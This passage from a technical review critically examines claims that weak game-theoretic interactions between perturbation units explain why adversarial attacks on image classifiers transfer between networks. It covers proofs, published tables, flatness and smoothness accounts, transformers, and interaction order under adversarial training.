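The sum in that theorem is δᵀHδ, which also includes each unit's "interaction" with itself, H_aa δ_a². This can change the conclusion. Suppose the top left entry of H is 4 instead of 0, and g = (1, 1). At equal size, the second step raises δᵀHδ from 5 to about 7.1, but the interaction between the two pixels falls from 0.5 to about 0.41, because the attack shifts towards the first pixel, which has strong curvature of its own. The theorem is about curvature along the attack, and applies to interactions between different units only if the self-terms are small.

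In their original proof, Wang, Ren and colleagues handle the self-terms by assuming that each is tiny compared with a sum over all pixels, which they checked on their CIFAR-10 networks with Softplus. They also dropped all terms above second order in δ and assumed that the higher powers of H are negligible because its entries are small. But small entries don't guarantee small powers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if every entry of H were 0.01, the entries of H² would be about 0.31 and those of H³ about 9.4. Whether these powers matter depends on the largest eigenvalue of H and the total step size. The later proof avoids this problem because its formula is exact for a quadratic loss, but it still omits all terms above second order.

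Wang, Ren and colleagues also tried to prove that three attacks known for good transfer have weaker interactions than the ordinary multi-step attack. The proofs differ a great deal in strength:

- **Momentum.** They analysed a modified version that moves along the running average of all gradients so far. In the example with g = (1, 0), this averages the new gradient with the old one, so the perturbation turns only half as far and the interaction falls from 0.0625 to 0.031. They concede that a proof for every type of momentum attack remains a challenge.
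- **Variance-reduced (VR) attack.** This attack averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise. The proof treats the differences between smoothed and unsmoothed derivatives as independent, normally distributed errors. In an exactly quadratic loss, the noise averages out and the VR attack equals the ordinary one, so its advantage must come from changes in curvature that the quadratic approximation omits.
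- **Skip gradient method (SGM).** Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. SGM relies more on the gradient through these connections. Here the argument is an analogy with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which the group had earlier shown to weaken interactions.

### The correlation in experiments

To test the hypothesis, Wang, Ren and colleagues attacked ImageNet images on two ResNets and transferred the perturbations to two DenseNets, then did the reverse. They used two kinds of penalty on large changes and varied the penalty's strength, but stopped every attack at the same L2 norm. For each setting, they plotted the average interaction on the source network against the average rise in the target network's margin. The two were negatively correlated for the pairs of networks they plotted.

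Each point in these plots is an average over images for one attack setting, so the plots don't show that the perturbation with weaker interactions transfers better for a given image. If one setting transferred much better on a tenth of the images and slightly worse on the rest, the averages could still slope downwards. The penalty also affects how evenly the perturbation spreads over the image, which may influence transfer regardless of the interactions.

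The comparison between different attacks is easier to check because Wang, Ren and colleagues published both the average interactions and the transfer results. In the table below, the first number is the average interaction on the source network, and the second is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged here over the six or seven target networks.

| Attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
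|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-step | 0.422 / 43.7 | 0.926 / 39.3 | 0.909 / 52.8 | 0.784 / 51.3 |
| VR | 0.097 / 70.2 | 0.270 / 72.5 | 0.242 / 82.6 | 0.137 / 80.1 |
| SGM | −0.012 / 74.1 | 0.037 / 72.3 | 0.395 / 77.2 | 0.308 / 79.3 |

On every source network, the ordinary attack has the strongest interactions and transfers worst by a wide margin. The prediction that whichever of VR and SGM has weaker interactions should transfer better holds less consistently. It clearly holds on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, but on DenseNet-201 the gap in transfer is under one point. On ResNet-152, SGM has about a seventh of VR's average interaction and transfers no better. Of the two, the attack with weaker interactions transfers better in 18 of the 26 combinations of source and target.

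The relation also fails across source networks. The ordinary attack's average interaction is more than twice as high on DenseNet-121 as on ResNet-34, yet the attack transfers better from DenseNet-121. Different networks produce class scores on different scales, so a raw interaction of 0.4 may be strong in one network and weak in another. At best, then, the correlation applies only to attacks on the same source network.

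### Penalising interactions

Correlations can't establish that weak interactions cause good transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore changed the interactions directly, by adding a penalty to the attack:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \left[\ell(h(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}(\delta)]\right]$$

Here ℓ is the classification loss on the source model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If interactions were only a by-product of whatever makes attacks transfer, penalizing them should not reliably improve transfer.

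With an L∞ limit of 16/255, penalizing interactions raised the attack success rate for all 39 pairs of a single source network and a different target network. The average rose from 44.0% to 63.6%, and the rate from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%. Attacks made on ResNet-34 also transferred better to three targets that had undergone a form of adversarial training, with success rates rising from 5–11% to 15–30%. Stronger penalties gave better transfer over the range tested, which is consistent with the penalty causing the improvement.

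Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with 1,000 images and three runs per attack, and found almost the same gains. For attacks transferred from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4, the interaction penalty raised the success rate from 36.5% to 63.7%, and the reported spread was less than one point for both rates. The new results also appear to correct an error in the original table, which gives the same success rate without the penalty, 31.7%, for L2 and L∞ attacks from VGG-16 to Inception-ResNet-v2. The new table gives 69.4% for the L2 attacks, which reduces the gain from 48 points to 11.

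All these success rates are somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters chose the best of 100 attack steps for each image by how well each step transferred on the other images, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. The comparison between the penalised and unpenalised attacks is still reasonably fair, since both benefited from this selection.

#### Where the penalty reduced success

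The penalty lowered attack success in a few cases. When the source was an ensemble of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, success fell from 99.9% to 94.1% on ResNet-152 and from 96.8% to 94.0% on DenseNet-201. Only the drop on DenseNet-201 was a loss of transfer, because ResNet-152 was part of the ensemble. Adding the penalty to SGM also lowered the success rate of attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, from 98.5% to 94.3%.

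In the cases where the penalty reduced transfer, the unpenalised attack had already succeeded almost every time, and the target was closely related to one of the source models. This fits the overfitting account. If source and target are alike, cooperation between pixels that fits the source may also work on the target, so suppressing it would weaken the attack. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 are also closely related, and the penalty raised the success rate of the ordinary attack from the first to the second from 88.6% to 95.3%.

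#### What the penalty changes besides interactions

An intervention is a clean causal test only if it changes nothing else that affects the outcome. To save computation, Wang, Ren and colleagues did not penalise the cells of their 16 × 16 grid one by one. They repeatedly drew a random group B of 32 cells and penalised

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus B) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

This is the surplus between the 32 cells and the other 224. For a quadratic margin, it is proportional on average to the mean interaction, so it is a reasonable substitute. The attacker benefits because the terms v(B) and v(N∖B) enter the attack's objective with a plus sign, so the penalty favors perturbations that still work when some or most of their cells are missing.

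The effect is large at the published settings. Once the source model misclassifies the input with high confidence, its classification loss is almost equal to the margin v(N). With λ = 1, the value used for ResNets, the loss and the penalty's v(N) nearly cancel, so the attack mainly maximises the margins of two partial perturbations. With λ = 2, the value used for the other networks, a higher margin for the full perturbation lowers the attack's objective.

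So the experiment may show that perturbations transfer better when the attacker optimizes them to work under random deletions. Many older attacks use a similar idea, including VR, which optimizes perturbations to work under random noise. A useful control would reward v(B) and v(N∖B) without subtracting v(N). If the resulting perturbations transferred equally well, low interaction would be a side effect of robustness to deletions.

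Wang, Ren and colleagues also used the penalty without any classification loss, and the perturbations still transferred moderately well. They suggest that reducing interactions damages the patterns the network uses to recognise the image. A simpler possible explanation is that minimising the surplus favours perturbations whose separate parts can fool the network. The surplus is most negative when each part raises the margin by itself and the two together add nothing further, as in the duplicate version of the cat example.

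The VR attack also gives reason to doubt that weak interactions are the main cause of transfer. It has no explicit penalty on interactions, yet its average transfer was better than that of the penalised ordinary attack for all four source networks in the table. The difference was small for ResNet-34 (70.2% against 68.8%) and 9 to 11 points for the others. If weak interactions were the main cause, VR should have weaker interactions than the penalised attack. This prediction is untested, because Wang, Ren and colleagues publish heat maps of the penalised attack's interactions but leave that attack out of their table of averages.

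### Twelve attacks and a common cause

Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the claim to twelve methods that improve transfer, and described weaker interactions as the essential reason these methods work. The methods include momentum, VR, SGM, attacks on a network's intermediate features, and adversarially trained source models.

They concede that transferability is hard to analyse mathematically because the attacker knows nothing about how the target differs from the source. They therefore add two assumptions about the networks. The first is that different networks use partly similar visual patterns to recognise a given class. The second is that well-trained networks rank the correct class first but usually differ in which wrong class they rank second or third.

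Suppose the source model ranks "dog" just behind "cat" for a photograph of a cat. An untargeted attack will then mostly push the image towards "dog", and much of that change does little to fool a target model whose second choice is "horse". If the source model spreads its remaining probability more evenly over several wrong classes, the attack mainly lowers the score for "cat", which should also work on the target model.

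Zhang, Wang and colleagues then prove, for single-step attacks and under a further assumption, that more balanced predictions mean weaker interactions. A small example shows the effect. If the class scores change linearly with the perturbation, the sum of interactions in the loss, including self-terms, is the variance of the changes in score, weighted by the probabilities p_k that the model gives the classes:

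$$\delta^{\top} H \delta = \sum_k p_k s_k^2 - \Big(\sum_k p_k s_k\Big)^2$$

where s_k is the change in the score of class k. Let "cat" have a probability of 0.8, and let each class score respond to its own direction in the image, with all these directions perpendicular and equally steep. If "fox" has the remaining 0.2, a single-step attack has a summed interaction of 0.32 per unit of squared size. If "fox" and "dog" have 0.1 each, it is 0.24.

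This argument supports the correlation but undermines the claim that interactions are the essential reason for transfer. Balanced predictions lower the interactions and, separately, keep the attack from pushing the input toward the wrong rival class. Interactions and transfer would be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other, because both depend on the balance of the source model's predictions. The argument also doesn't apply to targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance.

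The proofs for the twelve methods all ignore clipping and the sign function, keep only the second-order terms of the loss, and assume that the perturbation barely changes which ReLU units are active. If the active units stay fixed, the class scores are linear. The loss then has interactions only because it converts scores into probabilities, and the margin has none unless the highest-scoring wrong class changes. However, the published averages for VR and SGM are averages of interactions in the margin. The proofs and these measurements therefore concern different sources of interaction, so agreement between them is weaker support than it seems.

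Some of the comparisons also don't control for the size of the perturbation. For momentum and two other methods, Zhang, Wang and colleagues give both attacks the same total step size, which doesn't guarantee perturbations of the same norm. In the example with g = (1, 1), the modified momentum attack has an interaction of 0.56 and the ordinary one has 0.63, but both perturbations point in the same direction and the momentum one is shorter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't give a full derivation for several other methods. They argue, for instance, that one attack resembles SGM, and that another uses a shallower network and so is "very likely" to produce weaker interactions.

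### Flatness of the loss

A popular rival account concerns the shape of the loss around the finished adversarial example. If the loss has a sharp peak there, a slightly different model may have its peak elsewhere and give the same image a low loss. If the peak is broad, the image probably stays in a region of high loss. One of the twelve methods, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), looks for broad peaks directly:

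$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon_r} L(x + \delta + r)$$

The inner step finds the nearby change r that weakens the attack most, and the outer step chooses a perturbation that still works despite it.

Attacks that seek flat regions often transfer better. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report such gains and acknowledge that the theory behind them is underdeveloped. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical result in which flatness improves transfer when the attacker also controls the difference between the source models and the target. In its experiments, finding the worst nearby change separately for each source model gave better transfer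 than using one change for all of them.

Flatness alone isn't enough, because an image in a flat region of low loss doesn't fool the model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes this point and treats balancing flatness and attack strength as the main difficulty. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) adds that a region can look flat while the example still overfits the source model. It therefore combines two measures, one based on the loss values near the example and one based on how much the gradient changes there.

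Flatness measurements have the same problem of scale as interactions. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested an addition to five existing attacks and found that it improved transfer and reduced the average variation of the loss around the example in all five. But the paper warns against comparing flatness between attacks, since an attack that reaches a higher loss also tends to show larger absolute variation.

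Flatness and weak interactions often go together, but they are different properties. Suppose the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel. No pair of pixels interacts, yet each term can have a very sharp peak. Now suppose the loss depends on two pixels a and b through

$$\min\big(1,\; 10 \cdot \max(0,\, a+b-1)\big)$$

If an attack changes two pixels from 0 to 1 and raises the loss by 1, but changing either pixel alone has no effect, their interaction is 1. The loss can still be flat around the attacked image. Comparing perturbations with equal flatness but different interactions, or the reverse, could show which property matters for transfer. The penalty experiment can't show this, because it probably changed both properties.

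### Smooth models and similar gradients

Other researchers look for the explanation in the models rather than in the perturbation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, build on earlier work by Demontis and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and consider two quantities. The first is the smoothness of the source, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, averaged over images. A smaller value means a smoother model. The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the source F and the target G:

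$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|_2\, \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2}$$

If the similarity S is close to 1, a step that raises the source's loss also raises the target's. If the source is smooth, its gradient at the clean image remains a good guide throughout the attack. They also give a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on both similarity and smoothness. The bound uses the lowest similarity over all images, so it is more useful for showing that these two properties matter than for predicting a success rate.

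They observed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small image dataset, that adversarial training with small perturbations makes a network a better source, while training with large ones makes it a worse source, and they wanted to explain why. As the training perturbations grew, the source became steadily smoother, but its gradients became less similar to those of ordinary targets. The gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of similarity only when the perturbations were small.

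This pattern is a problem for the interaction account. The largest eigenvalue limits the sum of interactions in a small perturbation:

$$\delta^{\top} H \delta \le \lambda_{\max}\, \|\delta\|_2^2$$

A smoother source therefore has a smaller upper bound on its interactions. If weak interactions were enough for good transfer, the sources with the most adversarial training should have transferred best. This evidence is indirect, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not measure interactions and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller value. Still, Zhang, Wang and colleagues count the adversarially trained source among their twelve methods and argue that it weakens interactions, but they don't explain why more adversarial training eventually hurts transfer.

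Gradient similarity between the source and target models could help explain why an attack transfers better to some targets than to others. The average interaction can't explain this because it has the same value for every target, since it depends only on the source model and the perturbation. In the unpenalised attack from DenseNet-121, success ranged from 29.1% on Inception-ResNet-v2 to 88.6% on DenseNet-201.

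In other experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, gradient similarity and smoothness also didn't always increase together. Four common training methods that alter images or labels (Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing) all reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse, although label smoothing made the source smoother on both datasets. Penalising the input gradients during training gave the smoothest sources. Sources trained to have a flat loss with respect to their weights had gradients more similar to the targets', and attacks from the smoothest sources didn't always transfer better than attacks from these. Combining the two kinds of training gave the best results, including on three commercial image-recognition services.

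### Whether interaction adds anything to curvature

Zhang, Wang and colleagues equate the sum of all interactions with δᵀHδ, which for a small perturbation is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the attack. Under that definition, the claim that perturbations with weaker interactions transfer better means only that perturbations along less curved directions transfer better, which is close to the explanations based on smoothness.

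The usual definition excludes the self-terms, so it differs from curvature, but the difference is hard to connect with transfer. The 16 × 16 grid leaves out interactions inside each cell, so shifting the grid lines would change the average interaction without changing the perturbation, and therefore without changing its success on any target.

One might reply that real perturbations are too large for the Hessian at the clean image to describe them, especially in ReLU networks. That is true of a single pair's interaction, which depends on many partial perturbations. It matters much less for the average over pairs, which compares only what each unit adds when it arrives last and first. If each unit's own effect is nearly linear, then

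$$n(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] \approx \delta \cdot \big[\nabla v(x+\delta) - \nabla v(x)\big]$$

even when the whole perturbation is large. The right-hand side is the slope of the margin along the attack at the attacked image, minus the slope at the clean image. The average interaction is therefore roughly a measure of how much steeper the margin has become by the end of the attack, and two gradients would be enough to estimate it.

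Unlike curvature along one line, interactions can show which regions depend on each other and how that dependence changes with the number of other units present. The correlation plots and the penalty use only the average interaction, so they don't test whether this extra detail helps predict transfer.

### Evidence from transformers

Wang, Ren and colleagues experimented only on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, also examined vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them across the whole image. They attacked 50 ImageNet images and measured interactions between pairs of pixels at different orders, where the order is the number of other pixels visible during the measurement.

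With the convolutional ResNet-18 as the source, adversarial images with higher interactions at high orders transferred better. With the transformer Swin-T, they transferred worse.

Sumiyasu and colleagues used pixels of the attacked image as players, rather than units of the perturbation, and masked absent pixels instead of restoring their clean values. Their score also rises with the probability of the true class, whereas the margin falls. Their result is therefore not a replication of the earlier correlation, and a positive interaction in their game can't be treated as a positive interaction between perturbation units. But the two networks show opposite relations whichever sign is used, so at least this kind of interaction has no single relation to transfer across architectures.

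The cause of the reversal is unclear. Sumiyasu and colleagues compare it with earlier findings that attacks on convolutional networks mostly change fine detail, while attacks on transformers mostly change broad, smooth patterns. Training may matter as well as architecture, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training vision transformers may limit how well attacks transfer from them. Training the same transformer in several ways and measuring interactions between perturbation units each time would help separate the effects of training and architecture.

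## Interactions in small and large contexts

Measuring interactions separately at each order, as Sumiyasu and colleagues did, can show changes that a single average hides. Ren and colleagues used interaction order to explain why attacks succeed and what adversarial training changes. Their paper first circulated as *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Their players are image features, as in input attribution, rather than perturbation units. They replace each absent feature with its average value over many images, and compare the interactions in the clean image with those in the attacked one.

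### Splitting the output by order

The order-m interaction of features i and j is their average surplus over all contexts of exactly m other features. If Δv(i, j, S) is the pair's surplus in context S, then

$$I_{ij}^{(m)} = \frac{1}{\binom{n-2}{m}}\sum_{|S|=m}\Delta v(i,j,S)$$

where S contains neither i nor j. The order m runs from 0, where the rest of the image is masked, to n − 2, where all of it is visible. The ordinary interaction index is the plain average of these n − 1 values. In the earlier three-unit example, units 1 and 2 have an interaction of −2 at order 0 and +4 at order 1, which average to 1.

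Ren and colleagues prove that these terms, together with what each feature adds to a fully masked image, make up the whole output:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_i \big[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \sum_{i \neq j}\sum_{m=0}^{n-2} \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\, I_{ij}^{(m)}$$

Unmasking the features one at a time in random order shows where the weights come from. When k other features are already visible, a feature adds on average what it would add to a fully masked image, plus the sum of its average interactions of orders 0 to k − 1. Low orders therefore carry more weight because they affect more steps. Order-0 interactions affect all n − 1 steps after the first, while interactions of order n − 2 affect only the last.

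The average over all pairs has a simpler form. Let g(k) be the average output over all coalitions of k features. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[I_{ij}^{(m)}\big] = g(m+2) - 2g(m+1) + g(m)$$

In the three-unit example, the average gain is 0, 2, 10/3 and 10 with zero, one, two and three units present. It increases by 2, 4/3 and then 20/3, so the average interaction is −2/3 at order 0 and 16/3 at order 1. The units' individual gains sum to 6 points, and the weighted interactions add 2 × (−2/3) + 1 × 16/3 = 4, for a total of 10.

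The average order-m interaction is therefore how much the curve of average output against the number of visible features bends at one point. It does not show which features interact. Ren and colleagues base their main result on this average, so one could get the same result by masking images at random and recording the network's average confidence.

### Clean and attacked images

Ren and colleagues studied normally and adversarially trained versions of six networks on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16). They also tested PointNet++, a network for three-dimensional shapes, on the ModelNet10 dataset. The value v(S) was the logarithm of the probability of the true class. They divided each image into 256 cells, drew 200 random pairs, and averaged each pair's surplus over 100 random contexts at each order.

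The attacks were targeted and untargeted versions of projected gradient descent, with an L∞ limit of 32/255 and steps of 2/255. Ren and colleagues adjusted the perturbation for each image so that the class scores always changed by about 8 points. For an untargeted attack, this change was the fall in the true class's score.

High-order interactions fell sharply under attack, while low-order ones changed little. In the normally trained ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n dropped from 0.01 to −0.059. This means that as the last cells of a clean image appear, the network's confidence in the true class changes at a nearly constant rate, whereas on an attacked image each of the last cells raises that confidence less, or lowers it more, than the one before.

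The pattern held when masked cells were filled with zeros instead of averages, and for a ResNet-50 trained with randomized smoothing, a defence based on random noise. High-order interactions for the target class rose, as expected if the attack suppresses the true class and promotes another.

The supplement gives the absolute change at eleven orders in ResNet-18, as shares that add up to 100%. The table groups these shares and includes, for comparison, the shares each group would have if the change were the same size at every order.

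| Orders | Normal training | Adversarial training | Equal change at every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n to 0.5n (five values) | 5% | 27% | 45% |
| 0.6n to 0.8n (three values) | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.85n to 0.95n (three values) | 74% | 42% | 27% |

In the normally trained network, attacks change the highest-order interactions most, but these orders have low weights in the output. If we apply the weights, interpolate between the eleven orders and assume that all the changes have the same sign, orders above 0.8n account for only about a third of the damage done through interactions, and orders between 0.5n and 0.8n account for nearly half. In the adversarially trained network, more than half of the damage comes from orders below 0.5n. "High-order" therefore fairly describes attacks on the normal network if it means contexts of more than half the image, but the large changes near the full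 image matter less than they appear to on the curves.

The absolute values are harder to accept. In a separate test on ResNet-18 with a 32-step attack, the reported change grows from 0.15 at order 0.7n to 0.61 at order 0.95n. With 256 cells and the weights above, the orders from 0.7n upwards would by themselves lower the log-probability of the true class by more than 900, which is not credible for such a network. The pairs may have been unrepresentative, since neighbouring cells usually interact more strongly than distant ones, or the values may use a different scale. Comparisons between orders in the same network are more reliable than the absolute values.

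### Larger contexts contain more of the attack

Ren and colleagues take the result to mean that attacks mainly affect complex, large-scale collaborations between pixels. But an order-m measurement leaves at most m + 2 cells visible. At order 0.1n, about 28 of the 256 cells are visible, so the mask hides about nine tenths of the perturbation. At order 0.95n, almost all of it is visible. High-order interactions might change more just because more of the perturbation reaches the network.

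This doesn't happen automatically. For a quadratic function, as the curvature approximation showed, a pair's surplus is the same in every context. If H_ij are the second derivatives and a_i is the difference between a clean feature and its masked value, the surplus of features i and j is

$$a_i H_{ij} a_j \;\text{ on the clean image,}\qquad (a_i+\delta_i)H_{ij}(a_j+\delta_j) \;\text{ on the attacked one}$$

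If the attack did not change joint effects among three or more cells, it would change the interaction by the same amount at every order, however much of the perturbation the context contains. The measured change grows with order, so the attack must change these joint effects in the network.

The Harsanyi dividends w(T) show how many cells those effects must involve. Averaging over contexts gives

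$$I_{ij}^{(m)} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{\binom{m}{|T|-2}}{\binom{n-2}{|T|-2}}\, w(T)$$

The fraction of T's joint effect that counts at order m is the chance that a random context of m cells contains all the other members of T. A joint effect of just two cells counts in full at every order. For three cells, the fraction rises from about 10% at order 0.1n to 96% at order 0.95n. For ten cells, it rises from practically zero to about 70% between the same orders. A high-order interaction can therefore come from a joint effect of only three cells as well as from those of larger groups, since any group is likely to be visible when most of the image is.

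If an attack changed only the joint effects of three cells, the interactions at order 0.95n would change about nine times as much as those at order 0.1n. The ratio is 10 in the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and roughly 130 in the normally trained one. So the attack on the normally trained network must also change the joint effects of larger groups of cells, though this may be only a side effect.

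The attack may simply be fragile under masking. Suppose the average damage to the true class is proportional to the fourth power of the visible fraction of the attacked image. The change in interactions then grows with the square of that fraction and is about 90 times larger at order 0.95n than at 0.1n, which is fairly close to the measured 130. Such an attack would keep only a sixteenth of its effect with half the cells masked. That would be unsurprising, because the attacker optimised the perturbation only for the complete image.

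Two controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **Noise of equal size.** Add random noise with the same norm as the perturbation, and measure the same curves. If high-order interactions again change most, sensitivity at high orders is a general property of the network and its masked inputs, and attacks merely exploit it.
- **A fixed number of perturbed cells.** Perturb i, j and, say, 20 other cells in every context, then enlarge the context with clean cells only. If the change still grows with the order, interactions in large contexts really are more vulnerable. If it stays flat, the original growth came from revealing more of the perturbation.

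Ren and colleagues report neither control. They varied the strength of the attack from 4 to 32 steps and found a strong correlation with the change in high-order interactions. But this change grew by similar factors at order 0.7n (2.9) and order 0.95n (2.7), so stronger attacks had no special effect at the highest orders.

Their theoretical argument supports the simpler explanation. They set v(S) to the uncertainty about the class that remains when the features in S are known, and prove that I_ij^(m) then equals a form of conditional mutual information, the information about the class that i and j share once the context is known. They add that higher orders condition on larger contexts, which contain more of the perturbation and so are affected more by it. The proof does not involve an attack, and their claim about larger contexts is informal. As the quadratic example shows, more perturbation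 in the context does not guarantee a larger change.

### Low-order interactions after adversarial training

If attacks on adversarially trained networks do more of their damage to low-order interactions, high-order interactions must have become harder to attack. Ren and colleagues propose that this is because these networks learn class-specific low-order interactions. An attacker trying to make a photograph of a peacock look like a bicycle would have to build the bicycle's large-scale features from small features that clearly belong to a peacock.

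To test this, they define the disentanglement of order m:

$$D^{(m)} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\Delta v(i,j,S)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\,\big|\Delta v(i,j,S)\big|}$$

The ratio is 1 if the pair's surplus has the same sign in every context and 0 if the positive and negative surpluses cancel. A pair with a surplus of +1 in three quarters of contexts and −1 in the rest scores 0.5. With only 100 sampled contexts, random surpluses would still score about 0.1, because their average is rarely exactly zero. Adversarially trained networks had higher disentanglement than normal ones, especially at low orders.

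The measure shows that a pair's effect on one class is consistent across contexts, but not that the effect is specific to that class. Two cells could consistently raise the scores of both "peacock" and "pheasant". Comparing the same pair's interactions across classes would test class specificity directly. A high score can also come from a simpler function. If the function is quadratic, the surplus never varies with the context, so every interacting pair scores 1 at every order. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to make networks smoother. This alone could raise the disentanglement.

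Equalizing the effect of the attacks creates another difficulty. An adversarially trained network resists small perturbations, so changing its scores by 8 points probably takes a larger one. A larger perturbation changes every cell more, including the few visible at low orders. The shift towards low orders may therefore reflect the size of the perturbations as well as the features that the network learned. Also measuring with perturbations of equal norm would show how much of the shift is due to their size.

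Ren and colleagues also use the result to revise earlier studies' suggestion that adversarially trained networks rely more on the shape of the foreground object, whereas ordinary networks rely more on texture. They argue that the shape features are low-order interactions, which usually represent local shapes rather than the object's global outline. They support this with pictures of the contexts in which particular pairs interact most strongly.

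However, order depends only on how many cells are visible, not on where they are. A random context of 25 cells is scattered over the whole image, so it could contain pieces of a complete outline. A compact patch of 150 cells would count as a large context even if it covered only one side of the object. Adversarial training may well favour local shapes, but testing this would require varying the distance between cells separately from their number.

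### Explaining other defences

Ren and colleagues present the sensitivity of high-order interactions as a common explanation for several findings about attacks and defences. For instance, some detectors measure how much the output changes when they mask a single feature, and this change includes the effects of the highest-order interactions. Other findings concern frequency, rank, masking and whether an attack can be undone.

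#### Frequency and rank

Some researchers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail that changes quickly from pixel to pixel. Ren and colleagues compared the strength of each frequency with high-order interactions by how well each separates clean images from attacked ones. They measured separation with Fisher's discriminant ratio, which is the variance between the two groups divided by the variance within them. High-order interactions separated the groups better than the strength of any frequency did.

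The comparison with frequency spectra favours interactions. A frequency spectrum uses only the image, whereas the interactions use the attacked network's probability for the true class, which the attack lowers. That probability alone might separate the groups just as well. If so, good separation wouldn't show that high-order interactions are the "essential property" of a perturbation.

Other work had linked attacks to the high-rank components of an image, which compression discards first. Ren and colleagues reduced images to a quarter and then a sixteenth of their full rank. The first reduction raised the high-order interactions of attacked images much more than those of clean ones, which fits the idea that compression removes part of the perturbation. Further compression changed both low and high orders, but only the high orders responded very differently in clean and attacked images. Ren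 and colleagues conclude that interactions are the more basic explanation. The experiment shows that compression affects both the perturbation and the interactions, but it doesn't establish which of them explains the other.

#### Masking part of the image

Cutout is a training method that hides a random square of each training image. Ren and colleagues suggest that it works by removing high-order interactions, so that the network learns more robust low-order ones. Their proof compares the network's output on the full image with its average output after masking a random fraction α of the n features. This average contains no interactions above order (1 − α)n − 2, because no larger context remains.

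The proof is correct for any function, but masking also weakens the remaining orders. An order-m term loses a fraction αn/(n − 1 − m) of its weight, so masking 30% of the features (α = 0.3) removes about 30% of the weight at order 0 and about 60% at order 0.5n. The claim that masking only slightly affects low orders is therefore true only when α is small.

The experiment counted how many attacked ImageNet images the network classified correctly after individual pixels were masked, and compared this with masking a square that covers a quarter of the image.

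| Masking applied to the attacked image | Normal networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| square, 25% of pixels | 7–11% | 24–36% |
| random pixels, 10% | 20–29% | 22–25% |
| random pixels, 20% | 36–46% | 34–39% |
| random pixels, 30% | 44–56% | 39–46% |

The ranges cover ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Masking random pixels corrected many more images than masking a square, except at 10% masking on the adversarially trained networks. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that removing high-order interactions is a more basic defence than cutout.

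The setup makes the result easier to obtain. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the images were only just misclassified and a small change in the right direction could correct them. Random masking replaced each masked pixel with the average of its neighbours, which erases that pixel's part of the perturbation but preserves most of the picture. Cutout removes a whole square, which can include the animal's head. Random masking may therefore work mainly because it blurs the image slightly. Both methods were applied to finished attacks, but cutout is a training method, so the experiment doesn't test whether cutout training changes interactions.

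#### Undoing an attack

Ren and colleagues also tried to reverse attacks. They started from an attacked image and ran a second attack targeting the true class, with the same settings as the first. If the second perturbation undoes the first, the result should be closer to the clean image.

| L2 distance from the clean image | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, after the attack | 9.72 | 9.56 | 9.67 |
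| Normal training, after attempted recovery | 13.57 | 13.40 | 13.51 |
| Adversarial training, after the attack | 18.69 | 18.34 | 18.55 |
| Adversarial training, after attempted recovery | 11.45 | 12.68 | 13.26 |

Recovery brought the images closer to the originals only for adversarially trained networks. Ren and colleagues attribute this to low-order interactions, which depend on less of the perturbation and so should be easier to restore.

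The distances have a more direct geometric explanation. Two perpendicular perturbations of length 9.72 add up to one of length 9.72 × √2 = 13.75, almost exactly the distance for the normal ResNet-18. The other two normal networks fit equally well. So if both perturbations had about the same length, the second perturbation on a normal network was nearly perpendicular to the first. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the distances imply that the second perturbation pointed largely opposite to the first, with a cosine of about −0.8. This would be expected if the gradient of an adversarially trained network changes little along the way, so that the second attack can retrace the first. A smooth loss would have this effect regardless of the order of the interactions.

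### Sparse interactions

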